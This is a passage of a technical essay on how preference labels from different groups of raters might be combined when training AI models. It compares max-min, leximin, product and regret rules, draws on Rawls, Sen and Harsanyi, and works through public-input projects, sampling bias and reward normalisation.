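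The results were different for test labels on which a country's raters disagreed with the general model. Ordinary training predicted 27% of these labels correctly, weighting alone predicted 18%, and discarding plus weighting predicted 41%. *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* treats a very high score here as a sign of bias towards extreme views. But if a country's raters really do want something different, the fall from 27% to 18% means the weighting removed part of what a separate model was supposed to learn.

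## Choosing the response with the highest minimum support

Equal weights give a small group more influence, but the other groups together can still outvote it. The max-min rule prevents this by scoring each response on its support in the least supportive group.

### The rule and its guarantee

Let $S_g(y)$ be the support for response $y$ in group $g$. The max-min rule chooses

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; \min_g \, S_g(y).$$

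In the three-group example, the rule selects R3. Every group's support for R3 is at least 0.50, so any weighted average of the groups is also at least 0.50. The max-min choice has the best worst case over all possible mixes of users, which is useful to a developer who does not know what mix will use a product, but unnecessary for one who does.

The guarantee applies to groups, not individuals, so half of each group still prefers the baseline to R3. The rule would not work for individual raters with binary labels, because one rater who didn't prefer a response would reduce its minimum support to zero. The group version averages the labels within each group before taking the minimum, so it gives no special protection to a minority inside a group.

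This rule favors the baseline when the baseline is also one of the candidates. Compared with itself, the baseline has support of 0.50 in every group, if ties count as half, so another response can beat it only with support above 0.50 in every group. Any group, however small, can therefore keep the baseline in place, and whoever picks the baseline decides what happens when groups disagree.

An assistant can also vary its answers. Suppose one response has support of 0.9 in one group and 0.2 in another, and a second response has the reverse. Each has a minimum of 0.2, but an assistant that gives each response half the time averages 0.55 in both groups. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether people care about the average over many conversations or about each individual answer.

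### Ties and leximin

Two further responses show what the rule leaves out.

| Response | Support in A (800) | Support in B (150) | Support in C (50) | Supporters | Equal-weight | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| R4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 675 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| R5 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 925 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

R3 and R4 tie under max-min, although R4 has more support in two groups and no less in the third. Leximin breaks the tie by sorting each response's group scores from lowest to highest and comparing them position by position. The sorted scores are (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) for R3 and (0.50, 0.60, 0.70) for R4. The lowest scores are equal, but R4's second-lowest is higher, so leximin chooses R4. The sorting ignores which group a score belongs to, so the second-lowest score can come from B for one response and from A for another. Sana,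 Wu and Wells drew their panels with a lottery that applied the same ordering to raters' chances of selection.

Leximin never ranks a response below one that is worse for some groups and better for none. This guarantee matters less in practice because exact ties are uncommon in real data. One could treat small differences as ties, but then three responses may have no consistent ranking. With a tolerance of 0.04, for example, a minimum of 0.50 ties with 0.53 and 0.53 ties with 0.56, but 0.50 loses to 0.56.

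### Rawls, Sen and Harsanyi

The idea comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged to be just. He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. He argued that they would guard against the worst position because they would have no basis for estimating their chances, would care little about gains above the minimum they could secure, and might end up in a position they could not accept under other principles.

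The economist Amartya Sen set out the lexicographic version, now called leximin, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). Rawls mentioned it but expected real cases would seldom need it. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to groups and describes its measure as Rawlsian, treating population groups as individuals.

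The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known objection to max-min in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He thought people behind Rawls's veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone, and would therefore choose whatever gives the highest average welfare. Max-min gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, however small their gain and however large everyone else's loss. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would live a few more months with it. The cancer patient is worse off, so max-min gives that patient the drug.

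R5 shows that the same objection applies to groups. It has 925 supporters to R3's 500, but only 24 people in group C support it, compared with 25 for R3. Max-min selects R3 because of that one person in C, even though R5 has 426 more supporters in A and B combined.

Rawls had two replies. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he wrote that the principle applies to a society's basic institutions, not to small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. In *A Theory of Justice*, he had already considered a case in which an enormous gain for the better-off depends on a one-penny difference for the worst-off, and answered that such cases would hardly arise in a society with equal liberties and fair opportunity, because the prospects of different classes tend to rise together.

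These replies may defend Rawls's principle, but they don't defend a rule for choosing responses, because answering one prompt is a small-scale decision. Nothing makes the groups' support for a response rise together either, so cases like R5 can easily arise. Rawls's least advantaged people also have the poorest prospects over a whole life, whereas the worst-off group here is the one that likes a particular response least. That group could be the richest of the three, and a different group could be worst off on the next prompt.

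Harsanyi's approach also leaves open whether to weight people or groups equally. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 1,000 raters would choose the response with the most supporters. Someone with an equal chance of being in any of the three groups would use equal group weights. Both would choose R5 over R3, but they would disagree about R1 and R2.

The better argument for max-min is practical. Some arrangements, such as peace agreements, fail unless every group accepts them, so the lowest level of acceptance is the one that matters. Most prompts aren't like this, and for them something between the average and the minimum seems more reasonable.

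Konya and colleagues supply a formula for such compromises. Each group's support gets a weight of

$$e^{\alpha(b - S_g)}\, n_g^{\,\beta},$$

where $b$ is the lowest support in any group and $n_g$ the group's share of the population. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ the weighted average is overall support. With $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0$ it is the equal-weight score, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the minimum. Among the original three responses, starting from equal group weights, the choice moves from R2 to R3 once $\alpha$ passes about 1.1. Starting from one person, one vote, it moves from R1 to R2 at about 2.7 and to R3 at about 7.5. Nothing in the formula says which value of $\alpha$ is right, but it does make people state how much priority they give the worst-off group.

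### Policies for AI assistants

Konya and colleagues tested max-min on written statements. They ran the same process for three policies on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information. Each run took about two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved 1,500 or 1,600 Americans.

In the first stage, 250 to 300 people read about the issue, wrote their views and voted on each other's. Nobody could vote on every view, so a statistical model filled in the missing votes. The researchers then ranked the views by their lowest agreement rate in any demographic segment. GPT-4 turned the top-ranked views into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the facilitators kept 7 to 15 of them. Experts revised the draft, a second panel commented on it, and a third panel of 1,000 people voted on the result.

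| Policy | Overall support | Lowest segment | Which segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | Women, non-religious people, Black people, people with at most a high-school education |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | Followers of non-Christian religions |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | Republicans |

The vaccine result is the most impressive, since vaccines divide the parties and 87% of Democrats also supported that policy. It is still unclear how much max-min contributed, because the researchers didn't run a version that ranked views by overall agreement, and several rounds of editing came between the ranking and the final vote. Support in the lowest segment was only five or six points below overall support each time, so the groups may have agreed well enough for any sensible rule to produce a similar policy.

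Statements are also an easier case than responses, because drafters can leave out a point if no statement on it wins agreement in every group. An assistant has to reply to every prompt, even if only by refusing. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not directly handle issues where no consensus exists but somebody must decide.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

A second project used the rule in a setting where every group's consent did matter. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe their work with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil-society organisations, from April to July 2024. They treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as three groups. Because they expected unequal turnout and did not want to turn anyone away,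 they needed measures that did not depend on how many people from each group took part.

After separate dialogues within each group, about 120 people took part in a joint dialogue. The researchers used max-min agreement twice, first to shortlist participants' statements and then to report the final vote on polished versions. Five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% agreement in every group, and five messages to residents of the region each won at least 84%. The participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, so these figures are weak evidence of Israeli or Palestinian opinion in general.

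The max-min rule identified statements that all sides could accept, but it was a poor guide to which ones they cared about most. Participants also ranked the statements, and the demand for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages scored 0.88, while no other demand scored above 0.33. The score gives 1 point for a first place, ½ for a second, ⅓ for a third and so on, averaged equally over the groups. But when the five demands are ordered by their lowest agreement in any group, the ceasefire demand came fourth with 92%, behind a call to include civil society in peacebuilding discussions, with 94%. Among the messages to residents, a call to end occupation and settlement expansion had the lowest minimum, 84%, but came second in an instant-runoff count of the rankings.

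Konya and colleagues also warn that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones, so the rule could favour statements that are not useful. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested the related worry that vague wording wins support across divides. In four public consultations, they found no stable tendency for more ambiguous statements to have higher minimum support. This is mildly reassuring, but language models acting as raters produced the ambiguity scores, which matched human scores only moderately in the one domain where the researchers checked. A statement can also be bland without being ambiguous, such as a call to condemn violence.

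### Multiplying agreement rates

Those consultations took place on Polis, a platform where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. Polis has no recorded groups to work with, so it infers them by clustering people who vote alike. It then scores each statement by multiplying the groups' agreement rates:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

The product is never higher than the lowest agreement rate, and it falls to zero if any group unanimously rejects a statement. But a large enough gain in another group can make up for a loss in the worst-off group. Doubling one group's agreement exactly offsets halving another's. In the three-group example, the products are 0.064 for R1, 0.126 for R2 and 0.125 for R3, so R2 wins narrowly. R5 scores 0.43, far above R3, so the product rule avoids Harsanyi's objection.

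Dong and colleagues found that the product and the minimum closely tracked each other in the four consultations, each of which had two main opinion groups. The two measures can diverge more when there are many groups, and the product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. If 85% of each group agrees, the product is 0.72 for two groups but 0.20 for ten, so a cut-off chosen for two groups is unsuitable for ten.

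Anthropic used the product in an experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Moderation left 275 statements, and clustering the votes produced two opinion groups. The researchers took statements in order of their product score until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's existing list of principles. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, so at least 72.3% of each opinion group agreed with every chosen statement. Two opposing statements, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare, were left out because they lacked agreement across the groups.

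*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. The description fits people inside a group, where dissenters can still lose, but not the way the groups were combined. If two thirds of participants formed a group that agreed unanimously with a statement and only 20% of the rest agreed, the statement would have 73% support overall, but the product of the two groups' support would be 0.20, far too low to qualify.

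Huang and colleagues used the product to choose principles, not to weight anyone's preference labels. In constitutional AI, the training method they used, a language model compares responses against written principles and supplies the labels. The model trained on the public's principles and the one trained on Anthropic's used the same human feedback data. Huang and colleagues mention that every statement could be kept, with its score setting how often training draws on it, but they did not try this. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The public model showed less social bias than the Anthropic one on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about equally well in mathematics and language. Those results compare two sets of principles, so they don't show whether the product was a better way to select them than a simple vote.

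Choosing statements one at a time by agreement across groups can also leave many people with nothing they approve of, as Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*. In their example, a platform picks three comments for six users in two camps. The three highest-scoring comments all appeal to the same two moderates, one from each camp, and the other four users approve of none of them. The paper proposes a constraint called justified representation. If a platform shows $k$ comments to $n$ users, then in any set of at least $n/k$ users who all approve of the same comment, at least one must approve of something on the list. When the researchers applied the constraint to comments about campus protests, more people had a comment they approved of, and other measures of quality did not suffer. The constraint suits a list of principles,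 but it can't help with a single response that everyone has to share.

### Public-input projects since 2025

Developers have since collected preferences over actual responses, which would make a max-min rule for labels possible. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several contested prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It focused on preferences participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. Its account of the method includes no max-min rule or group weights.

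Other projects have mainly produced data. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released rankings from an OpenAI project, with written criteria that help explain them, and invited others to study how preferences differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) drew on representative samples from five countries, totalling 15,000 people. Anthropic's Public Record, a recurring survey of the general public, tracks attitudes to AI and how they differ between demographic groups. None of this is evidence that a developer has applied max-min to training labels in a public-input project. However, companies publish little about how they combine labels for their products, so outsiders might not know if one had.

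### Noise in the lowest score

When the max-min rule is applied to labels, the estimated minimum support is too low on average, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to come from a group whose sample happened to understate its support. Suppose true support is 0.50 in each of ten groups, and 50 raters are sampled from each. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.071, and the lowest of ten independent estimates falls about 1.54 standard errors below the true value on average. The expected minimum is therefore about 0.39, although the true minimum is 0.50.

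| Raters per group | 3 groups | 10 groups | 30 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 800 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Halving the bias in the estimated minimum support takes four times as many raters in each group. Dividing the same raters into more groups increases the bias, both because each group has fewer raters and because the minimum is taken over more estimates.

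The bias can change the ranking because it varies between responses. It is largest when all groups support a response about equally, because any of them can then come out lowest by chance, and it nearly disappears when one group is clearly below the others. Noise therefore counts against the evenly supported responses that max-min is supposed to favour. With ten groups of 50, suppose response P has true support of 0.50 in every group, and response Q has 0.42 in one group and 0.80 in the other nine. Max-min should choose P, but the expected minimum from the data is about 0.39 for P and 0.42 for Q, so Q will come out ahead more often than not.

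The three-group example is safer. R3 has equal support in all three groups, and its expected minimum falls only from 0.50 to about 0.46, which is still well above R2's 0.30.

The same effect complicates the results for AI policies. Konya and colleagues reported the lowest figure from 19 overlapping segments. If true support had been 75% in all of them, chance alone would have put the lowest observed figure at roughly 70%, which is what they found for medical advice. Some of the differences were real, since 80% of men and 70% of women supported that policy, and a gap of that size between two groups of nearly 500 is very unlikely to arise by chance. But a gap between the overall figure and the lowest one does not by itself show that any segment was less satisfied. The bias tends to make the reported minimum too low, so it is a cautious estimate.

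Comparing many responses creates an opposite, upward bias, because the response with the highest estimated minimum probably scored well partly by chance. A second vote corrects this, and the AI-policy project held one with new participants.

Several remedies exist, and each has a cost:

- **More raters, or a minimum group size.** Konya and colleagues defined their segments so that each had at least 100 people. With ten equal groups of that size, the expected minimum in the example above would be 0.42 instead of 0.39. But a size limit can remove the very groups that the rule should protect. Merging B and C to form a group of 200 gives R2 support of 0.60 in both remaining groups, so max-min switches from R3 to R2. The 70% of C's raters who prefer the baseline to R2 no longer show up in the figures.
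- **Shrinkage.** The formula given for equal weights helps here too. With $k = 20$ it raises the expected minimum for ten groups of 50 from 0.39 to 0.42, but it also raises the score of a group that really does object.
- **Splitting the raters.** Developers can use half of each group to find the least supportive group and the other half to measure its support. The second estimate doesn't inherit the first half's bad luck, but it uses half as much data, and the first half may pick the wrong group.
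- **Confidence bounds.** Ranking responses by the lower end of each group's confidence interval sounds cautious, but it gives small groups even more power. Support of 0.60 in a group of 50 has a lower 95% bound of 0.46, about the same as support of 0.50 in a group of 800. Using the upper end does the reverse and lets a group block a response only when there is good evidence that it objects.

A more fundamental change is to replace maximising the minimum with a threshold. Developers set a minimum level of support that every group must reach, then choose the response with the most overall support among those that pass. With a threshold of 0.45, R5 qualifies and wins easily, so a difference of one person in group C no longer decides the outcome. Konya and colleagues shortlisted statements with a threshold on max-min agreement. They worried that one mistaken low estimate among many subgroups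 could exclude a good statement, so they also admitted statements that did well under the method behind Community Notes, the fact-checking feature on X. That method infers the sides of a dispute from people's votes.

A minimum-support floor can reject a response because of sampling noise alone. If ten groups of 50 all have true support of 0.50, the chance that every group has observed support of at least 0.45 is only about 6%. A floor works much better if it rejects a response only when a group's support is significantly below it. For a floor of 0.45 and a group of 50, allowing for ten comparisons, that means observed support below about 0.27. This test rarely rejects a response by mistake, but it would usually miss a group whose true support was 0.35.

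## Making scores from different groups comparable

Support is a percentage of a group's raters, so every group is measured on the same scale. Most training methods use rewards instead, and applying a max-min rule to rewards requires knowing which group's reward is lower. Preference labels don't contain that information. They can show that group A prefers one response and group B the other, but not whether A is more satisfied with its second choice than B is with its first.

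### The missing zero point

Adding a constant to all of a group's Bradley-Terry rewards for a prompt leaves the predicted labels unchanged, but it can change which response a max-min rule picks. Suppose group A gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, while group B gives them 0 and 1. The rule picks the second response, because its lowest reward is 1 and the first response's is 0. If we add 3 to both of B's rewards, the lowest rewards become 2 for the first response and 1 for the second, so the rule picks the first.

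| | Response | A | B | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | $y_1$ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | $y_2$ | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| After adding 3 to B | $y_1$ | 2 | 3 | **2** | 2.5 |
| | $y_2$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Max-min selects $y_2$ with the original rewards and $y_1$ after the change, although group B prefers $y_2$ by the same margin both times. More labels would not help choose between the two versions of the rewards, because both predict the same labels. The average reward rises by 1.5 for both responses, so the two averages remain tied.

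The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, so matching the groups' average rewards over a whole dataset would not make the rewards comparable. In a trained reward model, the constants come from incidental factors such as the random starting values of its parameters. A developer who takes the minimum of raw rewards from separately trained models is partly comparing these arbitrary constants.

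### Consistency looks like strong feeling

Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change which response has the highest average, but rescaling them can. In the original example, doubling B's rewards to 0 and 2 breaks the tie in favour of $y_2$, and halving them to 0 and 0.5 breaks it in favour of $y_1$.

Labels do determine a group's scale, since larger reward gaps predict more agreement. But that scale reflects how consistently the raters choose. Suppose group $g$ has utilities $u_g$, meaning how much its raters actually value each response, and chooses with consistency $c_g$:

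$$P_g(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(c_g\,[u_g(y_1) - u_g(y_2)]\big).$$

The labels determine only the product of $c_g$ and the utility difference. A large product could mean that the raters care a great deal, or that they read carefully, follow the same guidelines or agree with one another.

When rewards are averaged with equal weights, a group with a large reward gap can outweigh the others. Suppose one group prefers $y_1$ 99% of the time, and two others prefer $y_2$ 80% of the time. The reward gaps in favour of $y_1$ are 4.60, −1.39 and −1.39, which average 0.61, so $y_1$ wins even though two of the three groups clearly prefer $y_2$. Giving groups equal weight in the loss instead averages their probabilities of preferring $y_1$, which gives 0.46, so $y_2$ wins. The more consistent group has extra influence under both methods, but its probability can differ from an even split by at most 0.5,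 whereas its reward gap has no limit.

Some researchers think that training on labels gives confident people too little influence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that, for linear rewards and normally distributed differences between responses, a model fitted to pooled labels weights each person's preferences by the average variance of their choices. For a single pair of responses, the variance is 0.25 for someone who chooses 50:50 and about 0.01 for someone who chooses 99:1. In one version of their example, 70% of people prefer response A to response B by 1 point, and 30% prefer B by 10. B's average reward is 2.3 points higher, but about 51% of labels favour A, so pooled training selects A.

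Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the usual loss with a count of the labels that the model ranks wrongly. If people's rewards vary symmetrically around the average, the majority on each pair favours the response with the higher average reward. In a test with simulated users, the method reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help in the 70:30 example, because it would follow the 51% majority there too. A minority with strong opposing preferences makes the rewards clearly asymmetric, so the method is a poor fit for disputes between large and small groups. Aouad and colleagues also allow that confident raters may be better informed rather than more deeply affected, in which case the gap of 10 would not measure how much the 30% stand to lose.

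### What each rule needs to know

Economists worked out in the 1970s which comparisons between people each rule requires. The framework came from Sen, who in 1970 started from everyone's utility functions and asked which changes to them should leave the collective ranking unchanged. For example, if adding a constant to one person's utilities carries no information, it should not affect the ranking.

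d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, applied this idea to several rules at once. They considered three or more options and required a ranking for every possible set of utility functions. The ranking of two options had to depend only on people's utilities for those two, and an option that was better for someone and worse for nobody had to rank higher. Treating each group of raters as one person, their main results are:

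| What one can compare between groups | Changes that must not affect the ranking | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate constant and scale for each group | One group decides every strict preference |
| Gains and losses, but not levels | A separate constant for each group, with a shared scale | Highest total utility |
| Levels, but not gains and losses | The same increasing transformation for every group | Leximin |

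The last two results also assume anonymity, here between groups instead of voters. The leximin result needs two further conditions. Groups that are indifferent between all the options must not affect the ranking, and the rule must not be the reverse of leximin, a rule that favours the best-off group. The proof uses an argument by the economist Peter Hammond, who showed that leximin follows from a condition about pairs of options. If two people disagree about which option is better, everyone else is indifferent, and one of the two is worse off under both options, the ranking must follow the worse-off person's preference.

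The first row qualifies the earlier point that Arrow's theorem does not apply directly to numerical rewards. If each group's rewards have their own constant and scale, the only rule that meets the conditions is still a dictatorship, in which one group determines the outcome.

Bradley-Terry rewards belong in the second row if developers assume that all groups choose equally consistently. They can then justify adding or averaging the groups' rewards, but not taking the minimum. If consistency differs between groups by an unknown amount, even the average has no firm basis. Anonymity gives each group the same weight, so a developer who wants population weights has to apply it to people instead of groups.

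The third row shows that max-min needs reward levels that are comparable across groups, but doesn't need meaningful units. Squaring all the original rewards in the first table changes A's from 2 and 1 to 4 and 1, and leaves B's at 0 and 1. Max-min still selects $y_2$, but the average now favours $y_1$. Any shared measure that puts groups in the right order would therefore be enough for max-min, but labels alone don't provide one.

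None of this shows which rule is fairer. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubted that levels would be easier to compare than gains in practice, and thought that an observer who could compare people at all should be able to compare both, so that both rules would be available. Their later handbook chapter, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002), adds that somebody must choose comparable utility functions before applying the theory, and treats this choice as a value judgement on which fully rational people can disagree. A developer who picks a way to normalise rewards makes the same kind of judgement, usually without describing it as one.

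One way around the theorems is to compare each response with the best or worst one available. The ranking of two responses can then depend on a third, which breaks one of the theorems' conditions, and the set of options provides the basis for comparing groups. According to the 2002 chapter, voting procedures can generate comparisons this way, but it is doubtful that the resulting rankings suit ethical evaluation.

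### Measures of how well a group is served

Different measures can favor different responses, even with the same rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses an example with three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$. One group, here called D, gives them rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and another, here called E, gives them 0, 10 and 1. The table compares only $y_2$ and $y_3$ on five measures because $y_1$ is never the best response. The starting model produces all three responses equally often.

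| Measure | $y_2$ for D, E | $y_3$ for D, E | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward above the group's lowest | 0.01, 10 | 0.02, 1 | $y_3$ |
| Support against $y_1$ | 50.2%, over 99.9% | 50.5%, 73% | $y_3$ |
| Gain over the starting model | 0, 6.33 | 0.01, −2.67 | $y_2$ |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0.01, 0 | 0, 9 | $y_2$ |
| Reward rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.1 | $y_2$ |

Subtracting each group's lowest reward removes the arbitrary constant, but max-min then selects $y_3$, which raises D's reward by 0.01 and lowers E's by 9. D's gap of 0.02 only means that its raters' labels split 50.5 to 49.5. The raters may hardly care which response is chosen, in which case selecting $y_3$ looks absurd, or they may form two factions with strong and opposite preferences.

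#### Support against a baseline

Applying max-min to support treats equal shares as equal claims, however strongly people feel, so it tends to overstate the claims of groups with mild preferences. If all of a group's raters slightly prefer the baseline, the group's support is zero, the lowest possible, even though they consider the response only slightly worse.

The baseline also sets the missing constant in each group's rewards, so the choice of baseline can change which response max-min selects. In the earlier example, A gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ rewards of 2 and 1, and B gives them 0 and 1. If both groups give the baseline a reward of 1, the lowest support from either group is 27% for $y_1$ and 50% for $y_2$, so max-min selects $y_2$. If A instead gives the baseline 3 and B gives it −1, the lowest support is 27% for $y_1$ and 12% for $y_2$, so max-min selects $y_1$. The more a group likes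 the baseline, the lower its support for every other response, and the more influence max-min gives it.

Aouad and colleagues assume an option that everyone values at exactly zero. This assumption doesn't affect the ranking by average reward, but under max-min it would amount to assuming that everyone is equally well off with that option.

#### Gain over the starting model

For a policy $\pi$, a group's gain is

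$$\text{gain}_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_g(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_g(y)].$$

Subtracting the starting model's score from each group's score cancels the constant. This makes the starting model the zero point for every group, which assumes that model is a fair place to start. If it already suits one group, that group has little left to gain and can look neglected. Suppose group A could gain at most 1 and group B at most 10, and training gives them 0.8 and 3. A has 80% of its possible gain and B has 30%, yet max-min treats A as the worst-off group.

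The groups' scores still differ in scale. If every group gains, developers could multiply the gains instead of taking the minimum, much as Polis multiplies agreement rates. Doubling one group's scale would then double the product for every policy and leave the ranking unchanged. But the product isn't meaningful when a group loses, and a max-min rule is supposed to protect the groups that lose.

#### Regret

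A group's regret is the reward it loses by getting the shared policy instead of the best policy for that group. Regret makes groups comparable by treating each group's best policy as an equally good outcome. Chidambaram and colleagues built a training method on this measure for cases where nobody has recorded the raters' groups, so the method infers types of rater from the labels.

The algorithm begins with one copy of the starting model for each type. It uses how well each copy predicts a rater's labels to estimate how likely that rater is to belong to each type. It then trains every copy by DPO, giving more weight to labels from raters who probably belong to that copy's type, and repeats both steps. The result is a separate policy $\pi^*_k$ for each type $k$.

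The next stage combines these into one shared policy with the lowest possible maximum regret. In place of a reward, the method uses $s_k$, the DPO score $s_\pi$ with $\pi^*_k$ as the policy. The regret of type $k$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*_k}[s_k(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[s_k(x,y)],$$

averaged over prompts. The unknown constant for each prompt cancels. Training alternates between measuring regret and giving more weight to types with high regret, with the usual penalty for drift from the starting model. Because that penalty also restrains each type's own policy, another policy can occasionally earn a higher reward, and the method counts negative regret as zero.

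Chidambaram and colleagues tested an early version on a simulated choice between three responses, each the favourite of one type of rater. The types made up 53.5%, 33.5% and 13% of the population. Ordinary DPO learned to give only the largest type's favourite, while the min-max version produced equal regret for all three. This shows that the method can recover hidden types and balance them in a simple setting. But all three types had rewards of the same size, so the simulation did not test whether differences in scale cause problems.

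For example, suppose A prefers $y_1$ by 1 point and B prefers $y_2$ by 1 point. Ignoring the penalty, the policy minimizes the maximum regret by giving each response half the time. If B's raters become more consistent and their gap doubles, the policy gives $y_2$ two thirds of the time. Groups with mild preferences, or whose members disagree with one another, have little regret whatever the policy does.

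A response's regret also depends on which other responses are available. Suppose A gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ rewards of 1 and 0, and B gives them 0 and 2. If the assistant has to give a single response, $y_2$ has the lower maximum regret, 1 against 2. Now add $y_3$, to which A gives 5 and B gives −5. The maximum regrets become 4 for $y_1$, 5 for $y_2$ and 7 for $y_3$, so the choice switches from $y_2$ to $y_1$. Adding $y_3$ therefore helps A, which prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, even though B's low reward for $y_3$ keeps it from being chosen.

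#### Normalised reward

Rescaling each group's rewards to run from 0 to 1 fixes both the constant and the scale, but it assumes that every group has the same amount at stake. For group D, it turns a gap of 0.02 into 1, which is a problem if the gap is only noise. D would need about 40,000 labels on that pair before a 50.5% share was two standard errors from an even split.

Rescaling a group's scores separately for each prompt assumes that the group has as much at stake in the format of a recipe as in a question about its religion. Rescaling once over all prompts lets some prompts matter more than others, but still assumes that every group has the same total stake. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) takes this second approach with individuals. It represents each person's preferences as a vector of weights on features of a response, and scales every vector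 to the same length.

Some training methods normalise rewards for technical reasons, which can unintentionally change the balance between groups. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) examines a reinforcement-learning method that scores several sampled responses relative to one another. When the size or variability of rewards differs between types of user, this normalisation favours majority preferences and those that are easier to learn. Equal weights in the loss therefore don't guarantee equal influence if a later step rescales the rewards.

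#### Prediction loss

A group's prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts that group's labels. A model that gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of 0.693 per label in every group, so the groups share a reference point. Adding a constant to all of a group's Bradley-Terry scores doesn't change the loss. Using this loss to find the worst-off group assumes that a group is worse served when its labels are harder to predict.

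Comparing groups by their raw loss can fail badly. Suppose one group's raters split evenly between two responses and the model predicts exactly 50%. The group's loss is 0.693, the lowest possible for an even split. In another group, 95% of raters prefer $y_1$, but the model predicts only 60%. That group's loss is 0.531, so it looks better off, even though a perfect prediction would have reduced its loss to 0.199.

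Subtracting the lowest achievable loss corrects this, leaving 0 for the divided group and 0.333 for the other. But estimating that minimum takes a lot of data from each group, and groups with mild preferences still have little influence. If 55% of a group prefer $y_1$ and the model predicts 45%, the model gets the majority preference wrong, yet the loss after subtraction is only 0.02.

Support seems the most defensible of these measures for reporting results, provided developers name the baseline and repeat the calculation with a second baseline. Regret is a useful check because it can reveal a large loss when the difference in support is small. If the same group is worst off on both measures, the choice between them matters less.

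### What is lost when people only compare responses

Better normalisation cannot recover information missing from the labels. Halpern and colleagues explain that with Bradley-Terry labels, populations with different average utilities can produce identical label shares, even when there are only two responses. For example, a population in which everyone prefers the response by a utility difference of about 0.05 would produce the same 51% share as the 70:30 population above.

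Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can cost. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model with consistency $c$. If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

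$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}.$$

At $c = 5$, someone with the largest possible utility gap chooses their preferred response 99.3% of the time. The formula then gives 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average utility. When $c$ is large, ordinary RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice the minimum given by the formula. Limiting drift from the starting model can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with $c$.

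*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the original paper, gives a more reassuring analysis. It finds that the loss depends on how closely the responses in the training data match those of the starting model. When the two match, RLHF can be nearly as good on average as the best possible policy. Otherwise some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. These results concern average utility, which can be high even when one group does badly. The distortion bounds also assume some comparability, because they place everyone's utility between 0 and 1.

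Ge and colleagues prove that one comparison per person is enough to find a response with nearly the highest average utility, which seems to conflict with the result from Gölz and colleagues. The results differ mostly because Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences are given the same overall strength before averaging, and that researchers can ask about any kind of difference between responses.

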